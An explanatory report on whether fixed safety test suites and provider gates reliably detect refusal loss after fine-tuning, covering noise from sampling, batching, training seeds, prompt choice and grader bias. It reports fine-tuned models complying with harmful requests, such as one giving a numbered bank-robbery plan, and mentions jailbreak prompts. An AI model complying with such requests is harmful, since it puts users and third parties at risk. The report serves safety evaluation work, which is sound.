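# Can a fixed set of safety tests reliably detect safety loss after fine-tuning?

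## What is a fixed safety suite, and why run it after every training change?

A fixed safety suite consists of a set of prompts, the settings under which a language model answers them, and a grader that labels each answer safe or unsafe. Most of the prompts ask for something the model should refuse to give, such as instructions for fraud. The developer runs the same prompts on each version of the model and compares the number of unsafe answers. This resembles regression testing in software, where programmers rerun old tests after every change to a program to catch anything that has stopped working. A safety regression is a real rise in unsafe behaviour from an earlier version of a model to a later one.

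Most of these training changes are fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour or suit it to a task. According to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered customers some way to do this or had announced one by January 2024. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the answers in the dataset become more probable.

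Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning corrections to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices called adapters. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter pair for it has one 4,096-by-16 matrix and one 16-by-4,096 matrix, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

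A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company's service saves a checkpoint at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) and keeps the last three. One training run can therefore produce several candidates for release, and a safety score applies only to the checkpoint that was tested.

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and an answer that declines is called a refusal. The flagged rate is the share of answers that the grader labels unsafe. Graders use different criteria. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) uses one grader that detects compliance with the request and another that detects harmful content. An answer that discusses a dangerous topic in general terms, with no usable detail,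 can be flagged by the first grader but not the second.

### One checkpoint, from prompt to decision

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) carried out the procedure on 138 fine-tuned models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. In one case, the reference model (the earlier checkpoint used as the baseline) was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned it with rank-16 LoRA for 200 steps of eight examples each, drawing the 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions with helpful answers.

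Their suite had 288 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Both models answered every request in at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), always choosing the most probable next token. Many developers instead sample each token at random in proportion to its probability, which is how users usually encounter the model, so the same checkpoint scores slightly differently on every run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covered 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, and one of its central questions was whether such scores repeat.

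A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, graded each answer as a refusal, a deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative, without the help requested), compliance or incoherent text. Only compliance counted as unsafe. The reference model complied with 2 of the 288 requests, a flagged rate of 0.7%, and the fine-tuned model complied with 170, or 59.0%. When asked for instructions on robbing a bank, the reference model said it could not fulfil the request, while the fine-tuned model gave a numbered plan that began with researching the bank's security.

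The last step is to decide whether to release the model. Cao and colleagues were not making a release decision, but they counted refusal as weakened when the flagged rate rose by at least 10 percentage points. A developer using that threshold would have blocked this checkpoint. The same rule would have allowed the release of the same model trained for as long on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because it complied with only one of 288 requests.

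### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They assembled 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. Their flagged rate was the share of answers that scored 5. One epoch on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, raised this rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively. Fine-tuning on ten deliberately harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate much more, from 1.8% to 88.8%.

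GPT-3.5 Turbo has two different starting points in those figures, 5.5% and 1.8%, with no training in between. Qi and colleagues attribute such gaps to the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's request. They varied it between experiments but kept it the same within each comparison. A developer who changes the system prompt between two runs of a suite can see an apparent regression even if the model has not been trained.

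The paper also proposed the practice this report examines, in which a developer tests a model on a broad collection of harmful instructions after fine-tuning and does not release it if it fails.

Later work has confirmed the main finding and made it more specific. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for repairing such damage, lists replications across families of open models and LoRA settings. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models crossed the 10-point line, and the results depended heavily on the kind of training data. Across seven chat models with three LoRA runs each, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly changed the flagged rate by a few points. However, the rate for OLMo-2-13B, an open model, rose by 23 to 35 points after training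 on GSM8K, the dataset that had not affected Llama.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four smaller models on sets of questions with checkable answers and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first epoch or two and then rarer again. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were back near their starting level, and only the smallest model had become worse on average. A developer who tests only the first checkpoint could therefore reject a recipe whose last checkpoint would have been fine. On the evidence so far, fine-tuning does not always damage safety, though fine-tuning on general instructions often does.

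The flagged rate sometimes falls after fine-tuning. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Google's Gemma-3-12B started at 7.3%, and all six of its runs on mathematics and medical questions ended lower, between 1.7% and 5.9%. The number of unsafe answers fell from 21 to between 5 and 17, so the smaller decreases amount to only a few prompts. A lower rate also does not necessarily mean a safer model. Qi and colleagues suspected that some of their longer-trained models had become worse at answering anything, including harmful requests.

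Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes of the safety loss. The model might forget its safety training, or training for helpfulness might conflict with harmlessness. Cao and colleagues tested one version of the first idea with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They trained it on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. The change from the original models appeared later, at the last token before the answer, where harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side. So the models could apparently still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but they refused less often. However, a probe shows only that the information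 is present, not that the model uses it, and the separation was weaker on requests from other sources.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, propose a mechanism consistent with this. When a model tends to refuse a harmless request because of how it sounds, and the training data contain a normal answer, training replaces refusing with answering. If the model learns this as a general habit, it also answers requests that it should refuse. In their experiments, this effect was large only when the model initially refused many of the training requests and a narrow rule about their wording was not enough to fit the training data. Ordinary instruction data did comparatively little damage in their setting, so the mechanism may explain only part of Alpaca's effect.

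These findings do not let a developer predict the effect on safety by reading the dataset, because GSM8K was harmless to one model and damaging to another. The damage also comes quickly. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, Cao and colleagues found a median rise of 9 points after only 200 training examples. Both are reasons to run the suite after every change, including small ones.

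### Gates at Microsoft and OpenAI

A gate is a rule that allows or blocks a checkpoint based on its suite result. Two large providers have built gates into the services customers use to fine-tune their models.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* (November 2025 version) describes two checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the Azure cloud service. The service screens the training data before training starts. After training, it simulates a conversation with the new model and looks for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the model produces such content "at above an acceptable rate", the customer cannot deploy it and receives a message naming the categories that failed. Customers cannot change the thresholds. The service keeps only the final verdict, "deployable or not deployable". Microsoft does not state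 in this document how many conversations it simulates or what rate it accepts, and customers cannot tell whether two checkpoints faced the same prompts.

OpenAI applies safety checks to all fine-tuned models, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. The checks cover 13 categories, including illicit advice, propaganda, threats and instructions for self-harm. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples fail in any category. The company also tells developers to run their own evaluations.

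That gate will soon have few new models to test, because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform in stages. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 7 May 2026 as the date when organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access, and 2 July as the date when those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it. Active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, where developers could run their own tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026. Microsoft, by contrast, extended the training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for current customers in early 2026.

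Both companies describe a limit on the new model's result and don't mention comparing it with the model before training. A limit on the result and a limit on the change can lead to different decisions. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. A 20% limit on the result would block that model even without fine-tuning, but it would pass Llama-3.1-8B if fine-tuning raised its rate from 0.7% to 19%. The choice of limit depends on its purpose and belongs in the decision rule.

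### Misses and false alarms

A gate can miss a real loss of safety, which sends users a less safe model, or raise a false alarm, which makes the developer lose a good checkpoint and spend time looking for a fault that isn't there. The counts in the table come from an invented case in which a team tests 100 checkpoints, 20 of which really did get worse. The team's suite has a power of 70%, meaning that it detects a loss of the size seen in those 20 checkpoints 70% of the time, and it raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 80.

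| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety regression** | Correct alarm: 14 | Miss: 6 |
| **No regression** | False alarm: 4 | Correct pass: 76 |

Of the 18 alarms, 4 (22%) are false, although the false-alarm rate is only 5%. Of the 82 passes, 6 miss a real loss. Both shares would change if the team's training caused losses more or less often, even with the same suite. The meaning of a pass therefore depends on how often regressions occur and how well the suite detects them.

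Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell which cell a result belongs in. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed OpenAI's safety check. The developer then reran an older job that had once passed, using the same data, seed and parameters, and it failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. This looks like a false alarm caused by a fault in the safety check, but a change in OpenAI's training software could also have made the new checkpoint worse, and the developer saw nothing that would show which had happened.

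### Three questions for one score

Part of the difficulty is that developers use a single score to answer three questions, and evidence that answers one may be of little use for the others.

The Llama checkpoint clearly got worse on these 288 prompts. Sampling error can't explain the change, because the claim covers only these prompts and the models' answers involved no random draws. Grader error might explain a rise from 2 unsafe answers to 6, but it can't plausibly explain the rise from 2 to 170.

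*Did it get worse on similar prompts?* Users will not type those 288 sentences, so the developer wants to know about the much larger set of requests that the suite stands for. The score is only an estimate for that larger set, and its error depends on how many prompts there are and how the developer chose them. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning repeatedly weakened safety more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for their other categories. A suite with few prompts of those kinds would have shown a smaller loss in the same models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the verdict on a fine-tuned model can change with the choice of benchmark.

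*Does this training recipe usually make models worse?* A recipe is the combination of data, method and settings. A team that retrains every month on fresh data needs to know about the recipe, and one checkpoint is only one trial of it. Cao and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on Dolly three times, changing only the training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. The model started at 7.3%, and the three checkpoints scored 9.7%, 14.6% and 18.1%. A gate that blocks rises of more than 10 points would have passed the first two and blocked the third. Each verdict could be right about its own checkpoint, but a developer who trained only once would have seen just one of the three results. For this question, the three runs count as three observations, however many prompts each model answered. A longer suite would measure each checkpoint more precisely, but only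 more training runs can show how much the recipe's results vary.

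## How much does the score vary when nothing important has changed?

Scores vary with the training seed, but a single checkpoint can also score differently when a developer runs the same suite on it twice. Its answers can differ from run to run, and the grader can label the same answer differently. The developer needs to know how large this variation is before drawing conclusions from a rise of two or three points.

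### Random choices in the answers

A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. Before this conversion, the software divides the logits by a setting called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

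*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four chat models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A sampling seed fixes the random draws of tokens and, unlike a training seed, does not affect the weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or compliance. On average, 24.9% of the requests received more than one label across their 20 answers.

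| Temperature | Requests with more than one label in five answers (mean of four models) | How often one answer matches the majority of five (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 92.8% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 90.3% |

The last column comes from a different grader, Llama 3.1 70B. It slightly overstates how often a single answer matches the majority of five, because the single answer is one of those five. When Larsen pooled all 20 answers, a single answer matched the majority 92.5% of the time.

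Most suites label answers only as safe or unsafe, which hides some of these changes. Counting partial help as unsafe reduced the 24.9% figure to 17.8%, and counting partial help as safe reduced it to 11.4%. The changes were also concentrated in a few topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, all 15 self-harm requests received the same label on at least 16 of their 20 answers, but only 11% of the 112 copyright requests did.

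Larsen tested models as their developers had released them, while *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, from Canada's National Research Council, looked at the same problem after fine-tuning. The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Alpaca and on Dolly, using 14,624 examples from each. They repeated each combination with five training seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, which gave 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from training Llama on its own answers to the same questions. They tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, which has ten unsafe requests in each of 44 categories, and a fine-tuned Mistral model graded the answers.

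To measure rerun noise, the 440 prompts were run five times at temperature 0.7 on each original model and on one fine-tuned version of it. The five scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned checkpoints than for the original models. When asked for insults aimed at Asian students, one checkpoint told the user to be ashamed in one run and called the students an enemy and a threat in another.

Larsen concludes that a single answer per prompt is unreliable and recommends at least three. This is sound advice for measuring how a model treats one particular request. But a gate normally uses the total across prompts, which can be much steadier than the individual labels.

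### From changed labels to a changed score

Suppose a suite has n fixed prompts, the model answers each prompt K times, and the grader labels an answer to prompt i unsafe with probability pᵢ. If we record an unsafe label as 1 and a safe label as 0, the variance of a single label is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero for a prompt that always gets the same label and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the two labels are equally likely.

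The flagged rate is the sum of all nK labels divided by nK. Variances of independent labels add up, so the variance of the sum is K × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Dividing a quantity by nK divides its variance by n²K², which leaves:

**Rerun variance = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n²K)**

The square root of the score's variance is the standard error, the typical distance between one measured score and the average of many reruns. About 95% of rerun scores fall within two standard errors of that average.

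If 88 of a test's 440 prompts are equally likely to get either label, and each of the other 352 always gets the same label, then with one answer per prompt the variances sum to 88 × 0.25 = 22. Dividing by 440² gives 0.000114, and the square root is 0.0107, so the score's standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. The difference between two such runs has twice the variance, so its standard error is 1.5 points.

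In this example, about 44 labels (a tenth of the suite) change from one run to the next. Roughly half change from safe to unsafe and half the other way, so the number of unsafe labels typically moves by six or seven. Over five runs, about 83 prompts (19%) would get more than one label, which is close to Larsen's average at temperature 1. The labels on a fifth of the prompts can therefore change between runs while the score stays within about two points of its average.

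Larsen's figures give a similar result. At temperature 1, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority 9.7% of the time. If each of the 876 requests had that chance of an unusual label, the standard error of the total would be 1.0 point. It would be lower if a few very unstable requests produced the same number of unusual labels, as Larsen's copyright results suggest.

Two models with the same average flagged rate can differ in how much their scores vary between runs. A model that always answers the same 44 of the 440 requests and never answers the rest scores 10% on every run. A model with a 10% chance of answering each request also averages 10%, but with a standard error of 1.4 points. This is the largest possible standard error for that average, because the variance of a single run's score across reruns cannot exceed s(1 − s)/n, where s is the average score and n is the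 number of requests.

When a model refuses nearly everything, its score has little room to vary, which helps to explain why fine-tuned models can be noisier. The score of the Llama model that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca rose from 0.7% to 59.0% on 288 prompts. They used greedy decoding, but with random sampling the standard error could have been at most 0.5 percentage points before fine-tuning and 2.9 points after it.

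### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

The same prompt often produces different answers even when the temperature is set to zero, which removes the random draws. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

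Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that the differences come mainly from batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on how many requests are in the batch. That number changes with traffic, which a developer testing a model through an online service cannot see or control. A common earlier explanation was that the parallel processors in a graphics chip (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives identical results every time.

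The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the engineers replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

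Rounding changes a token only when the two leading candidates are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's predictions for sequences processed alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 predictions, all of them among the 4.3% with the smallest gap between the top two logits. In a second comparison, there were 320 changes with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and none with 32-bit numbers.

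They also found that batching had no effect on sequences of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried. With sequences of 384 tokens, it had no effect in batches of 32, but in batches of 8 or 16 it changed the gap between the top two logits in more than half of the predictions. A developer who tested only the longer sequences would have wrongly concluded that the system was deterministic.

Small changes accumulate over a long answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, it was 1.9 points on the same problems and 0.9 on a set of 500. The variation almost disappeared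 with 32-bit numbers. One wrong step can spoil a mathematics answer, so these results may overstate the effect on refusals. But they suggest that greedy decoding does not guarantee a stable score for reasoning models.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured the effect on safety labels directly. In three small models at temperature zero, changing the batch size changed 0.51% of the labels. Kadadekar then read 63 candidate cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words, and the automatic scoring had labelled the two refusals differently. This correction lowered the rate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the suspect cases, 22 labels changed with the standard software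 and none with the batch-independent version.

For a suite of 440 prompts, 0.51% is about two labels, and even 2.39% is only ten or eleven. In the 15-model test, labels changed in both directions, with 159 going from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

Larsen's figure of 7.8% at temperature zero is much higher, partly because it counts any disagreement among five answers and uses three labels. The grader ran at temperature 1, and its randomness also contributed. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the 876 requests, and the grader labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. A grader may also lean consistently in one direction, which reruns don't expose.

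Greedy decoding removes most of the variation in the total score between reruns, at least for models with short answers, but it tests only one of the many answers that users might get. If fine-tuning raises the chance of an unsafe answer from 5% to 40%, the greedy answer may still be a refusal. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the Llama checkpoints averaged higher flagged rates at temperature 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral showed no clear difference. Both models in a comparison need to be tested at the same temperature.

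### Retraining with another seed

Everything so far concerns a checkpoint with fixed weights. Retraining with a new seed produces different weights, even if the data and settings are identical.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes five Llama checkpoints, fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs, that differed only in their training seed. Their flagged rates ranged from 73% to 82%, the largest gap the paper describes. The researchers attribute the gap to the seed, but they seem to be describing the tests at temperature 0.7, where randomness in the answers also adds noise.

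For a score near 78% on 440 prompts, rerun variance gives a single run a standard error of at most 2.0 points. With only that much noise, the lowest and highest of five runs would differ by 4.6 points on average, or by about 2.5 points if the standard error were 1.1. A nine-point gap is therefore hard to explain without a real difference between the checkpoints. That gap is the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so a typical gap would be smaller.

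Cao and colleagues' three Gemma runs avoid most of this ambiguity because they used greedy decoding. Their scores were 9.7%, 14.6% and 18.1%, with a mean of 14.1%, a standard deviation of 4.2 points and a standard error of the mean of 2.4 points. All three checkpoints scored worse than the original model's 7.3% on these 288 prompts, but there is some doubt about the recipe's average, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 25%, which includes 7.3%. The interval is this wide because three runs are too few to estimate the spread well.

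In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 base models with a billion weights each the same safety training, using two different seeds for each model. They collected 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals), enough that rerunning the test would barely change a model's average. The safety-training seed, which affected only the order of the examples, accounted for 19% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse. The rest came from the data and randomness in the original training, neither of which varies when a developer keeps fine-tuning the same base model.

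Two models that differed only in this seed were vulnerable to almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for rerun noise. Any difference between their averages was therefore probably a shift shared by many prompts, which would explain why a longer suite does not average it out.

Fixing the seed doesn't fully solve the problem. Chang and colleagues repeated one model's original training twice, using the same seed, starting weights and data order. After safety training, the copies were only slightly more alike than models trained from different seeds, because tiny numerical differences had grown during training. These were full training runs of 100 billion tokens, so a short fine-tuning job may diverge less.

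Repeated answers from one checkpoint cannot show how much scores vary between training runs. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a safety-training method, kept the trained weights fixed and generated new answers five times, because retraining every model with several seeds would have taken too many resources. The results barely changed, but the paper acknowledges that this does not replace retraining.

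### Noise from the choice of prompts

A different set of 440 prompts would have produced a different score. This matters only if the developer wants to draw a conclusion about similar requests that aren't in the suite. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators often calculate an error bar by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n. According to NIST, this error bar is valid for the larger population but too wide for the benchmark's own questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when the evidence about similar questions is inconclusive.

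Suppose that 44 of the coin-flip suite's 352 stable prompts always draw an unsafe answer and the other 308 never do, so that the average score is 20%. Rerun noise is still 1.1 points, but the usual formula gives √(0.2 × 0.8 / 440), or 1.9 points, because it also includes the differences between prompts. If the model answered each prompt a thousand times, rerun noise would almost vanish, but any claim about similar prompts would still have 1.6 points of uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

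Most of the noise from the choice of prompts disappears when a developer compares two models on the same prompts. A suite that happens to contain many difficult requests raises both models' scores, so the choice of prompts adds noise to the difference only if fine-tuning changes pᵢ by different amounts on different prompts. If fine-tuning leaves every pᵢ unchanged, the choice of prompts adds no noise to the difference.

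Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise on pairs of models across many benchmarks. When both models answered the same questions, the noise from their answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. For two models trained from the same checkpoint, which is a closer parallel to fine-tuning, it was about a sixth of the standard error from the answers on 500 programming tasks.

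On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of the difference between two models' scores at 6 points if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question reduces it to 4 points, and averaging many answers to each question reduces it further, to between 1 and 2 points.

All of Wang's data come from tests with correct and incorrect answers, so the ratio may be different for safety suites. Temperature can also change which source of noise is larger. On a test of code reasoning, the choice of questions added more noise at temperature 0.2, and variation in the answers added more at 0.8. A model that nearly always refuses has little noise in its answers, while fine-tuning often damages some categories of request much more than others. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model always answer 22 of 440 requests that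 it used to refuse. The score rises by 5 points with no noise from the answers, but the choice of prompts gives that rise a standard error of 1.0 point.

This calculation also treats the prompts as a random sample from some larger set. SORRY-Bench uses ten prompts chosen by its designers for each category, so the error bar covers other prompts they might have written in the same way, but not everything users might ask.

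### What to count for each question

The variances of the separate sources add, so each of the three questions developers ask about a score needs its own total. The figures below combine the examples above. Both models have the same 88 coin-flip prompts, and fine-tuning makes the new model answer 22 requests that the old one always refused. Scores vary across training seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the developer trains once.

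| Question | Sources of noise to include | Standard error of the rise, 1 answer per prompt | With 10 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this checkpoint get worse on these prompts? | Answers | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Did it get worse on similar prompts? | Answers and choice of prompts | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Does the recipe usually make models worse on similar prompts? | Answers, choice of prompts and training seed | 4.4 points | 4.2 points |

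Sampling ten answers per prompt greatly reduces the error for the first question but hardly changes it for the last. Five training runs with one answer per prompt would reduce the last figure to 2.4 points with half as many answers from the new models, but training is usually the expensive part. The size of the rise that these errors would hide also depends on the number of prompts in the suite.

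### Testing the reference model against itself

To measure rerun noise, a developer can run the suite twice on the unchanged reference model and treat the second run as if it came from a new checkpoint. This doesn't require knowing any of the probabilities pᵢ. Any difference between the runs must be noise, and if the gate blocks the second run, that is a false alarm.

Counting the discordant prompts, those whose labels differ between the two runs, is a better guide than comparing the totals, which may happen to agree. For each prompt, the probability of two different labels is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is also the variance of the difference between the two labels. If D of the n prompts are discordant, the standard error of the difference between the two runs' scores is therefore approximately √D / n. With 44 discordant prompts out of 440, it is √44 / 440, or 1.5 points, as in the coin-flip example.

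The same principle applies to more than two runs, where one estimates the variance for each prompt and then combines the results. Wang compared this with the common practice of taking the variance of the total scores, using a simulation of 100 coin-flip questions and five runs. The estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions, and would typically be wrong by about 70%, compared with about 3%.

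This shortcut doesn't work for training seeds, because a new seed can shift the results on many prompts in the same direction. Only the spread of total scores across training runs shows that kind of shift, and five runs give just a rough estimate of that spread.

The two runs should use the number format, software and batch sizes that the developer will use for real comparisons. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty first repeated each test under identical conditions and found no changes. They then changed the batch size, so they could attribute any changes in the results to batching. A developer can isolate the grader in a similar way by grading one saved set of answers twice.

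With a hosted model, it also helps to repeat the suite on different days. If the total moves by much more than √D / n, something such as an update to the model or the grader has probably shifted many labels together. The suite can also change. In the GPT-4o-mini tests in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the researchers had to drop ten of the 440 prompts after OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign material.

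Repeating the suite on the reference model may understate the noise in the fine-tuned model's scores, since fine-tuned checkpoints often vary more from run to run. Running the suite twice on one fine-tuned checkpoint shows whether that one does.

Repeating the whole fine-tuning recipe with several seeds measures training noise. In 2025, one GPT-4o-mini run cost the Canadian researchers $17.42 on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, so five runs would have cost about $87 and $190 respectively. They repeated only the Alpaca run. The fine-tuned models were safer than the original on average, perhaps because of OpenAI's own safeguards, but their scores still varied widely between seeds.

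The 50 checkpoints trained on Llama's own answers suggest another control, because this training goes through all the usual steps but teaches the model very little that is new. The flagged rate ended slightly above the original model's and far below the rate after training on the human-written answers. On the Dolly questions, it fell after the first epoch. A developer who sees a similar rise after training on real data has little reason to blame the data.

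## Does the automatic grader judge the old and new model alike?

Running a suite twice shows how much its score varies by chance, but it does not reveal mistakes the grader makes every time. These mistakes do limited harm to the comparison if they are equally common for both models. However, fine-tuning can change how a model writes, and a grader that is accurate on the old style may be less accurate on the new one. The share of responses it flags can then change even though the model is as safe as before.

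### How grader errors enter the score

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. If a share p of all answers is unsafe, the grader correctly flags p × sensitivity. The other 1 − p are safe, and it wrongly flags a share 1 − specificity of those. Adding the two gives:

**Flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)**

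This simplifies to (1 − specificity) + p × J, where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses J as a measure of grader quality. If the error rates are the same for both models, the first term cancels, and the measured change is J times the true change. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity has a J of 0.88, so a real rise of 10 points appears as 8.8. With 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the same rise appears as 5. Equal error rates therefore make a real loss harder to detect, but they don't create a rise where there is none.

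If the grader's errors change with training, the measured unsafe rate can change even when safety doesn't. Suppose 5% of each model's answers are unsafe and the grader catches 90% of them (90% sensitivity). If it wrongly flags 2% of the reference model's safe answers (98% specificity), it flags 6.4% of all that model's answers, 4.5% correctly and 1.9% wrongly. If it wrongly flags 7% of the new model's safe answers (93% specificity), the wrong flags rise to 6.65% of all answers and the total to about 11.2%, although the new model is just as safe.

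Specificity matters most here because most answers are safe. A five-point fall in sensitivity would have lowered the flagged rate by only a quarter of a point.

The same error can also hide a safety loss. If the grader's specificity is 93% on the old model's answers and 98% on the new model's, the flagged rate falls from 11.2% to 10.8% even though the true unsafe rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that solves the formula for p:

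**p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / J**

To correct the score, the developer estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled. The correction works only if these estimates hold for the model under test. In the example with no real change, applying the old model's 98% specificity to the new model's score gives an unsafe rate of 10.4%, which enlarges the false rise from 4.8 points to 5.4.

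Fiedler found a much larger distortion in real data. On biology questions from an exam-style benchmark, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate, because J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened the false gap to 33 points. A model and its fine-tuned version usually write more alike than two unrelated models, but a developer can't assume that J is the same for both.

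### A rise in Korean that the grader overstated

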